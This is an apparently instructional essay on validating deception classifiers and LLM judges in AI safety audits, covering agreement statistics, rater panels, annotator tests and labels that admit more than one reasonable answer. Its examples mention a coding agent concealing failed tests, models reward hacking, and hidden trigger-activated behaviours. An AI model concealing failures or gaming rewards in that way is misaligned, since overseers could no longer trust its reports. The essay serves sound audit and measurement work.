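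Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this scale. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). If the 97.6% figure still held, about 2.3 million of the automatic removals were mistakes. The 97.6% figure also covers only cases where the system acted, so it measures precision, not sensitivity.

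Appeals provide evidence about individual mistakes, but they don't give an error rate. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal procedures. Users are more likely to contest decisions that look wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably much lower than 30%, but some people never appeal a wrong decision.

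Appeals can also reveal violations that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, including those about content that stayed online. According to Courthouse News, it reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of the refusals. It overturned 83% of TikTok's refusals. This is consistent with 97.6% of TikTok's automated enforcement decisions being correct, because the 97.6% mostly covers content that TikTok acted against, while the 83% covers complaints about content it left up.

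### What safety audits can borrow

Auditors can train raters on the rubric, hide some transcripts with settled labels among the rest, send some transcripts to a second rater and recheck a random sample of finished work. They could also add an appeals process that lets the model's developer challenge flags and outside researchers challenge decisions not to flag. Outside challenges matter because a developer has little reason to point out deceptions that the classifier missed.

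When a platform's moderators disagree about whether a post breaks the rules, the policy team can decide the question and tell everyone to follow its decision. Auditors often can't do this. Moderators will then agree more often, and the company can legitimately measure how consistently they apply the policy. But their agreement doesn't show that the policy captures harm. A company could decree that all lock-picking instructions are harmful and get nearly perfect agreement, even though its moderators would be removing harmless advice for locked-out tenants.

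Appeals Centre Europe largely judges platforms by their own standards. Its chief executive said that in more than two-thirds of its hate speech decisions, platforms had failed to enforce their own policies. An auditor can similarly settle the meaning of "concealment" by adding a rule to the rubric, as long as the published claim is about concealment under that rule. If the claim is about what people in general would consider harmful or deceptive, a rule that makes raters agree removes some of the evidence of what they think.

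### Disagreement as data

Raters can still disagree about values after training. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 sets of ratings from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 posts from X, with a median of six people per post. The raters scored how strongly each post expressed 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and humility. They practised on four made-up posts with clear answers, then took a four-post test and needed at least two right to pass. For one real post, which pointed out that some disabilities are invisible, all the raters saw concern for others and none saw tradition, but they disagreed substantially about humility.

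The researchers measured agreement by correlating two people's rankings of the 19 values in the same post. The average correlation was 0.201, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This somewhat understates agreement, because two people who each see one faint but different value in a post and agree that the other 17 are absent get a slightly negative correlation. The calculation also leaves out pairs who agree that a post contains no values. But the raters also differed noticeably on the original scale of 0 to 6, where one person's score was on average 1.1 points from the mean of the others.

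Some of the disagreement was predictable, which careless mistakes would not be. Careless raters and a weak test, which required only two right answers out of four, therefore don't explain all of it. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The researchers also trained a model to predict each person's ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.294 with people's ratings when it aimed for the consensus, and 0.334 when it also used the person's answers to 25 extra questions asked after the main task. The gain was modest, and some people may have consistently misunderstood a value's definition. Still, a different mix of raters could have produced different reference labels for the same posts, so averaging more ratings from the same mix would not remove the problem.

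Auditors should ask raters for their reasons as well as their labels. For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, people wrote down what they wanted a model to do or avoid in response to particular prompts, so that researchers could see which values lay behind their disagreements. An auditor should correct the label if a rater misread the log, and clarify the rubric if raters interpreted the same rule differently. If two raters understand both the transcript and the rule but disagree about whether an omission matters, the auditor should keep both labels.

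### Keeping only the items on which people agree

Another approach is to drop the contested items. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* to build a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

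At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve this, as agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. When a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but these figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons.

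Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. They estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who gave the reference label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

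The filtering makes the benchmark more useful. If people agree only 53% of the time, a model that scores 55% might be as good as an expert or might be guessing. With human agreement at 77%, the best model's score of 60% shows a real gap between the model and the researchers. But each label is still one researcher's preference, not a consensus of the field or even of the ten researchers, and one person supplied about 40% of the labels. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' judgments went against the label.

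The filtering also removed most comparisons between proposals written for the same prompt, which are the judgments researchers have to make. After discussion, 285 of these comparisons remained, excluding ties, but only 18 met both the confidence and score requirements. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. The filtering probably dropped pairs because of these differences in expectations and priorities, leaving a test of the easier choices.

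The same thing would happen in an audit of deception. Suppose raters agree on 140 of 200 transcripts and the classifier matches them on 133 of those. The auditor could report 95% accuracy on the agreed transcripts, but the classifier will also label cases like the other 60 when it runs on the full set. The auditor should also report that raters disagreed on 30% of the sample, and how many of those transcripts the classifier flagged. If it flagged 50 of the 60, much of the published deception rate may depend on cases that the accuracy figure left out.

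## Measuring how far raters agree with each other

Two raters who label 200 transcripts and agree on 140 of them have a percent agreement of 70%, but some of that agreement may be due to chance. If each rater flagged 1% of the transcripts at random, they would agree on about 196. Several statistics are designed to correct for chance agreement, but they can give very different values for the same labels when the behaviour is rare.

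### Three corrections for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the raters' agreement with what they would reach if each kept flagging the same share of transcripts but picked them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one rater flags a share *a* of the transcripts and the other a share *b*, then

chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. It suits studies where two raters both label every item and the labels have no order, such as falsification, equivocation and concealment.

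Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and paired at random. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for researchers who sort interviews, documents and similar material into categories, according to Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024). With two raters and unordered labels, alpha usually comes out close to kappa. But *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) also gives methods for any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales. On a numerical scale from 1 to 5, for example, alpha can count a disagreement between 1 and 3 as four times as serious as one between 1 and 2. An auditor who sends each transcript to three people from a pool of ten should therefore use alpha.

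The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for data in which nearly every item gets the same label. It has the same form as kappa, but for two labels the chance term is

chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of *a* and *b*. There are versions for more raters, more categories and ordered labels.

Suppose two raters label two validation sets of 200 transcripts, one with many deceptive transcripts and one with few:

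| | Balanced set | Rare-case set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 90 | 5 |
| Only the first rater flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 90 | 175 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the balanced set, each rater flags half the transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.5 under both formulas, and kappa and AC1 are both (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the rare-case set, each rater flags 15 transcripts, or 7.5%. Random flagging at that rate would produce agreement of 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = 0.28. The chance term for AC1 is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.139, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.88.

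### Which number to trust when cases are rare

Gwet argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that kappa corrects too much for chance agreement, because raters guess only on hard cases, if at all, so only those cases can produce agreement by chance. In one example, two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three types and agreed on 65. Kappa was 0.32, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.53.

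Nobody knows which items a rater guessed on, so Gwet estimates the share of such items from the labels. The more lopsided the labels, the smaller this estimated share. For the rare-case set, the formula assumes that guessing played a part in 28% of the transcripts and that the raters agreed on half of these by luck, which gives the 0.139. This estimate is questionable because, when raters flag half of the items, the same formula assumes that guessing played a part in all of them, even if every case was obvious.

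Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, raise the more basic objection that the term 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two random raters would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and can be high even when raters agree no more often than chance. If two raters each label 90% of items positive, they must agree on at least 80% of them. At that minimum, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In the rare-case set, raters who flagged 7.5% of transcripts at random would get an AC1 of about 0.84, so the 0.88 is little evidence that the real raters can recognise deception.

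*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for AC1. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew which bar was longest, so they could estimate how much agreement was due to luck from how often two people agreed on a wrong answer. They resampled the pairs of answers into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. In sessions with labels split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Across all sessions, percent agreement tracked true reliability better than any of the chance-corrected measures.

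However, Zhao and colleagues define true reliability as the share of all items on which raters agree for reasons other than luck. When labels are split 99 to 1, nearly all of those items belong to the common category, so raters could score well while failing on the rare one, which is what an auditor of deception mostly cares about. In the rare-case set, when one rater flags a transcript, the other agrees only a third of the time (5 of 15), compared with 90% in the balanced set. Kappa reflects that difference and AC1 doesn't, so kappa is the better indicator of this problem. The auditor should also publish the four counts, because readers can calculate all of these statistics from them.

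Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, so a low value doesn't prove that the raters are bad. Suppose two raters each had the error rates of the classifier in the running example, catching 90% of deceptive transcripts and correctly passing 95% of honest ones, and made their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.72 on a set that was half deceptive, but 0.13 on ordinary traffic, where 1% of transcripts are deceptive. AC1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.89. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore misleading unless the behaviour was about equally common in both.

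Kappa is also imprecise when there are few positives. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.51 in the rare-case set, but from 0.72 to 0.88 in the balanced one. Adding likely positives to the sample makes the estimate more precise, but the auditor should state the mix and not present the result as the kappa for ordinary traffic.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Most papers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended these divisions as a guideline but acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* also gives a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, who used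 the same boundaries but called the range up to 0.20 "poor". The paper adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

Krippendorff set a stricter standard, advising researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These cutoffs are also conventions, since no calculation shows that labels become safe to use at 0.80. A sensible minimum depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

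Labels for kappa such as "moderate" and "substantial" can make small differences look important. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested three candidate judges of chatbot refusals on 50 answers. The one they chose had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") with one human rater and 0.61 ("substantial") with the other, but a difference of 0.04 on 50 answers could easily be noise. Barmina and colleagues note that the labels are debated, and they use the kappas only to choose between judges.

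Vach and Gerke warn against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. An auditor who ignored this warning could call the agreement in the rare-case set "almost perfect" when its kappa is only "fair".

### How unreliable labels limit an audit

It is more useful to ask what a given level of reliability allows an auditor to conclude. Suppose raters score each transcript from 0 to 10 for how misleading it is, and the auditor wants to know whether the classifier's scores rise and fall with theirs. For scores like these, reliability is the share of the variation that reflects consistent differences between transcripts and not noise. The correlation between two comparable raters' scores gives an estimate of it. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

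highest possible correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5 and the classifier has a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on their correlation is √0.45, or about 0.67. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the best the classifier could achieve against that rater, even though it might look disappointing. A similar limit would apply if the auditor compared the rater's scores with another measure, such as users' complaints.

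The correlation between two measures can exceed this ceiling if they share errors, for example if the rater and the classifier both mistake long, detailed reports for honest ones. The formula also needs reliabilities of this kind, so using a kappa for yes/no labels gives a rough guide at best.

Averaging several raters' scores raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

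reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which raises the correlation ceiling in the example from 0.67 to 0.82. Reliability would reach 0.83 with five raters and 0.91 with ten, so each extra rater adds less than the one before.

The formula can also show when a panel is too small. In the study of values in social media posts by Epstein and colleagues, the average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.201. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, the average of six raters per post (the study's median) would have a reliability of about 0.60, and reaching 0.80 would take about 16 raters. These figures are rough because the formula assumes raters are interchangeable, and in that study people's own values affected what they saw in the posts.

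### Raising agreement with a better rubric

Hiring more raters costs money, but a clearer rubric and better training can make each rater more consistent. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. An LLM judge rates simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated conversations with the first version of the rubric. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The paper attributes this to limited training and unclear distinctions between the response options.

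The developers then reduced the five options to four: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Raters also received training and a form with 30 specific, defined items. For example, failing to give a 24-hour crisis resource when one is needed is rated as high potential for harm. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians apply this version to 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

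The three clinicians were not unanimous on 25% of the ratings. Pairs of raters disagreed about 17% of the time, compared with 57% in the early trial. The new rubric may not explain the whole drop, because the conversations and most of the procedure changed too. Raters also got feedback after every 30 conversations. All of them worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and guidelines may have inflated agreement.

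An alpha of 0.77 passes the minimum of 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues used, is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, and allows only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. The clinicians' most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm, which made up 27.5% of the mismatched pairs, a pattern that can't be seen from any of these benchmarks. The most serious failure determines the rating for a whole dimension, so two clinicians' ratings can end up at opposite ends of the scale if only one of them marks a serious failure.

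Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a newer version in which the judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, one at a time. The questions start with the most serious failures, and the judge moves to the next dimension as soon as it finds one. Belli and colleagues report that this structure made both clinicians and judges more consistent, but they cite the study with an alpha of 0.77, which tested an earlier version. Bentley and colleagues say that updated versions need their own validation.

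### Raw agreement and kappa for LLM judges

Researchers also use these statistics to compare a judge's labels with human ones, though many still report only raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks where the judge chooses between two answers. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa there, at 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and about 10 points on RewardBench.

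Chance agreement can't explain all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a verdict can favour either answer or call a tie. At that rate, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out items that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties. The gap of 33 to 41 points therefore can't be used as a general discount on other published agreement figures.

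The choice of benchmark also matters. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum protocol before anyone deploys an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and measure whether it favours a position.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with its randomness setting at zero and without reusing stored responses.
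4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, covering both preferences and correct answers.
5. If agreement between runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

An auditor whose classifier reads one transcript at a time would have to adapt the checks for position bias, perhaps by reversing the order of the labels in the prompt. The protocol also doesn't require measuring how well the human raters agree with each other, so the auditor should add that step.

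### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The fifth step is included because a judge can be both consistent and biased. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between runs of any judge, 0.992, but it repeated the same position bias each time. Every answer appeared in both positions, yet the share of verdicts it gave to the answer in first position was 19 points away from an even split.

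Raters can agree on wrong answers. In the hardest version of the bar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the two longest bars differed by a single pixel. Two raters agreed 52% of the time, but more than a third of those agreements were on the wrong bar. The researchers knew this only because they had set the lengths themselves.

Those mistakes were mostly due to chance, but raters in an audit can also make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having the same training or missing the same information. In the earlier example, the raters who saw only the coding agent's final message all missed its decision to hide failures. Twenty more raters who saw only that message would make the wrong label look more certain. To find the mistake, the auditor needs evidence outside the ratings, such as the agent's reasoning.

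## Comparing the classifier with one rater or with several

Suppose one rater labels 200 transcripts as deceptive or not deceptive, and the classifier gives the same label on 180 of them. The classifier's true accuracy could be well above or below the 90% that an auditor might report, because the rater makes mistakes too.

### What a match with one rater implies

If the rater is right about 170 of the 200 transcripts (85%), the classifier could be right about as few as 150 (75%) or as many as 190 (95%). In the worst case, the rater is right in all 20 disagreements and the classifier repeats all 30 of the rater's mistakes. In the best case, the rater is wrong in all 20 disagreements, so the classifier repeats only the other 10 mistakes.

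The same reasoning works for other figures. Let *a* be the share of items on which the classifier matches the rater, *r* the share on which the rater is right, and *x* the share on which both are right. With yes/no labels, the classifier is also right whenever it contradicts a rater who is wrong, which happens on a share 1 − *a* − *r* + *x* of the items. Adding the two shares gives

true accuracy = 2*x* + 1 − *a* − *r*

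Since *x* is at least *a* + *r* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *r*,

*a* + *r* − 1 ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|

With *a* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.85, this gives the same range of 75% to 95%.

In this example, the rater is right 85% of the time, so a perfect classifier would match the rater only 85% of the time. This classifier matches the rater more often than that, so it must have repeated at least 10 of the rater's mistakes. An auditor who keeps rewriting the prompt to push agreement above 85% is making the classifier repeat the rater's mistakes.

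The auditor doesn't know *r* and can't estimate it from one rater's labels. A second rater puts an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. When two raters give opposite yes/no labels, exactly one of them is right, so if they agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%. It could be much lower if they make the same mistakes. A second rater can therefore show that the labels are unreliable, but not that they are reliable.

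Like any figure for overall accuracy, these limits say little about rare behaviour.

### How much a small sample can show

Even if the rater is never wrong, a small validation set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the classifier matches the rater on 45 of 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 79% to 96%. The interval is 85% to 93% for 180 matches in 200, and 87% to 92% for 450 in 500. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when a share is close to 0% or 100%. Sensitivity is calculated from the true cases only. If 10 of the 50 items are deceptive and the classifier flags 9 of them, the interval for its sensitivity is 60% to 98%.

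The rater's mistakes widen the range further. If the rater is right 85% of the time, 45 matches in 50 are compatible with a true classifier accuracy from about 64% to 100%.

These intervals assume that every label adds separate information, which isn't true when many labels come from a few transcripts. Suppose the 50 items are claims made by agents in five long transcripts, with ten claims in each. If the classifier misunderstands one agent's task, it may get all ten of that agent's claims wrong. A standard approximation is

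effective number of labels = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of labels, *m* is the number per transcript, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's mistakes within a transcript. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 labels are worth about 9 independent ones, and the interval for 90% agreement widens to roughly 58% to 98%.

In the *LH-Deception* check, all 16 judgments came from a single interaction, so they can't show how the judge's accuracy varies between interactions. Where they can, auditors should label fewer items per transcript and include more transcripts. Otherwise, they should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole transcripts instead of individual labels.

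### Would another person have done better?

Whether 90% agreement between a classifier and human raters is good depends on how hard the task is, so it is usually compared with how often people agree with each other on the same items. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) report both rates in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring, or had another model write instructions for getting high scores. LLM judges then decided whether the trained model's chain of thought, or the written instructions, stated the plan to cheat. In two of the three tasks, judges also decided whether the final response cheated.

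Two people labelled 120 of these decisions without seeing the judges' answers, 15 for each combination of judge and task. The judges matched the human labels 88% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the two people matched each other 93% of the time (kappa 0.85).

The pooled figures slightly overstate how well the judges did on difficult items. In two of the eight combinations, the judge and both people gave all 15 items the same label. Without those 30 items, the judges' agreement falls to 84% and the people's to 90%.

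The most difficult combination concerned a task that rewarded models for endorsing the delusions of users who trusted AI. The two raters had a kappa of only 0.33 on whether a chain of thought revealed a plan to do this, although they disagreed on just three of the 15 items. The judge matched one rater on 14 items (kappa 0.63) and the other on 11 (kappa 0.19). If Biddulph and Carroll had used only one rater, their result would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

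Biddulph and Carroll also repeated the judgments on 500 chains of thought and 500 sets of instructions, using a different model as judge. The two judges disagreed on 4.2% of the sets of instructions and 18% of the chains of thought, including 38.5% of those from the delusion task. In that task, the models with the highest cheating rates stated their plan about 45% of the time, according to the original judge. They estimate that this would rise to about 75% if the second judge were always right. Their main finding, that written instructions reveal cheating more often than chains of thought do, would still hold. The original judge is therefore good enough for that comparison, but the 45% figure is not reliable.

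### Why averaged ratings flatter a judge

This benchmark is misleading if it compares the judge with an average of several raters but compares the raters only with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give different advice to users with different Chilean names. LLM judges scored the advice from 1 to 5 for how technical and how helpful it was. Five people, four of them co-authors, checked 198 answers, with three people scoring each one.

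For technicality, the judge's scores correlated at 0.557 with the average human score, while pairs of people correlated at 0.307 on average. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.423 and 0.147. Abeliuk and colleagues say the judges probably seemed to do better than people because averaging smooths out the noise in individual scores.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how much averaging explains. If pairs of people have a correlation of 0.307, one more person's scores should have a correlation of about 0.42 with the average of three others. For helpfulness, where the correlation between people was only 0.147, the expected figure is about 0.22. Averaging explains some of the gap, but the judges still did better than another person probably would have. Part of the remaining gap may come from selection, since the researchers reported the model that correlated best with the human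 scores for each quality. The low correlation between people on helpfulness also means there was little shared judgment for any judge to match.

A majority vote has the same effect on yes/no labels. Suppose three raters and a classifier are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 68% |
| Classifier with one rater | 68% |
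| Classifier with the majority of the three raters | 74% |
| One rater with the majority of the three raters, including that rater's own vote | 84% |

The classifier is exactly as good as each rater, but it looks better if the auditor compares 74% with 68% and worse if the comparison is with 84%. A fair comparison measures the classifier and a rater against the same other people.

### The alternative annotator test

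Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, build this fair comparison into a test of whether a model can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how well that rater's label and the classifier's label match the labels of the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the classifier does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the omitted rater does at least as well as the classifier. Ties count towards both.
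3. Test whether the classifier's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of human labelling. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each rater, correcting for the number of tests.
5. Pass the classifier if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied between questions about the same material. With images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. An auditor should therefore test falsification, equivocation and concealment separately, because a classifier may be able to replace people for one but not another.

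The allowance for experts is large. Suppose an expert and the classifier tie on 84 of 100 transcripts, the classifier does better on 4, and the expert does better on 12. Counting ties for both, the classifier's share is 0.88 and the expert's is 0.96. The gap of 0.08 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2, so the classifier wins, even though the expert did better on three times as many transcripts. The allowance reflects what experts cost, but a safety auditor also has to consider the harm the classifier's extra mistakes could do.

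Rare behaviour causes a worse problem, because a classifier that never flags anything can pass easily. In a random sample of 100 transcripts with one deceptive case, it would tie with accurate raters on 99 and lose on one. An audit of rare behaviour would need the modification that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced labels.

The test also treats the other raters as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the judge with the best possible score on their measure always gives the majority's label. If most raters miss a concealed failure, a classifier that finds it will get a lower score for doing so.

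In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used the test before scoring schoolchildren's science answers with GPT-4o. Human raters scored a random sample of about 10% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the human raters and 0.752 with GPT-4o included, and GPT-4o won against every rater. The researchers used GPT-4o to score the full dataset only after it had met criteria they had set in advance.

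Since the test compares the classifier with particular raters, each of them has to label enough items. If an auditor sends each transcript to three people from a large pool, each person may label too few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that works without records of who gave which label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items that have at least three human labels, replaces one label per item with the classifier's, and recalculates alpha. By default, the classifier passes if the results show with enough confidence that the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. If the human raters have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so alpha has to stay above 0.67 after the swap.

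Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best of five prompting methods. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that the raters agree too little for a model to preserve their agreement. They also warn that a classifier can pass without reflecting the views of a smaller group of raters, which matters in audits of harm to minorities.

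### Items with several reasonable labels

All of these comparisons become harder to interpret when more than one label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. For example, when the coding agent reports that "the core tests pass, and some edge cases may need another look", a careful rater could defend labeling the report as either equivocation or concealment. Forced-choice rating makes the rater pick one label, while response-set rating lets the rater mark every label that seems reasonable.

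An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), distinguishes three causes of variation in forced-choice ratings. Raters may interpret an item differently, make careless mistakes, or consider several labels reasonable and have to pick one. Forced-choice ratings alone generally can't show which of these happened.

This can lead an auditor to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose that for 100 ambiguous transcripts, every rater thinks both "deceptive" and "not deceptive" are reasonable. When they have to choose one, they choose "not deceptive" 80% of the time. Classifier A also marks both labels as reasonable, but when it has to choose one, it chooses "deceptive" 80% of the time. Classifier B marks only "not deceptive" as reasonable and always chooses it. If the choices are independent, A matches a rater's forced choice 32% of the time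 and B matches it 80% of the time. The auditor would pick B, even though A marks the same labels as reasonable as the raters do for every transcript.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though a typical audit might lose less. The earlier version had found a difference of 34% with five models and a single dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. It assessed judges on how they would be used, including how well they matched human raters' decisions about which outputs to block and how well they estimated the share of toxic outputs.

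For a yes/no question, an auditor can fix the problem by adding a third option for cases where both answers are reasonable. This option should be separate from "can't tell", because a rater may have all the evidence and still think either label is defensible. If the rubric has more than two labels, raters can mark every label they would accept. This takes more effort, and some raters may mark several labels to avoid a difficult decision, so the auditor should ask for a reason whenever a rater marks more than one.

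The auditor still has to decide when an ambiguous transcript counts as deceptive. They could count it if at least half of the raters consider "deceptive" a reasonable label or, more strictly, only if at least half consider it the only reasonable label. Rater data can't show which rule is correct, so the auditor should publish the rule they used and, if possible, the rate of deceptive transcripts under both.

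### Validating the final label

Many audits combine several classifier decisions into one label. Suppose a classifier makes three decisions about each transcript and gets each one right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the final label wrong, the final label is right only about 86% of the time. An auditor who validated each decision separately might report 95% accuracy.

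For this reason, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) validated final labels in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They had developed a way to make a model describe hidden behaviour it had learned in training, such as switching to French when a trigger appears. LLM judges decided whether each description was correct and sorted the incorrect ones into types, such as made-up behaviours and generic claims about chatbots. Four people (the first author and three volunteers) and two AI models then labelled samples of the descriptions without seeing the judges' verdicts.

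On the main question, whether a description matched the hidden behaviour, the judge had a kappa of 0.53 with the majority label of all six raters. Its kappa was 0.61 with the first author but only 0.31 with the majority label of the volunteers, who had labelled fewer items. The author may have understood the task better or shared assumptions with the judge's prompt. The labels aren't enough to tell which. In either case, the judge would have looked more reliable if the author had been the only rater.

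Another judge labelled correct descriptions "broad" if they went beyond the training examples. The human raters upheld only 36% of the "broad" labels they checked, and all six raters together upheld about 30%. For one hidden behaviour, the judge labelled 420 of 500 descriptions "broad". Kutsyk and Zieliński estimate the true number at roughly 110 to 150.

They also recalculated their published rates using the labels from the validation. According to the judges, an older method produced made-up behaviours in 59% of descriptions and the new method in 29%. The corrected figures were 59% and 35% using all six sets of labels, and 51% and 40% using only the volunteers'. The new method did better in every version, so the validation supports the claim that it makes up fewer behaviours. But the reduction falls from 51% with the judges' labels to 41% with all six sets and 22% with only the volunteers',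 so the paper's claim that the method "roughly halves" the rate is overstated.

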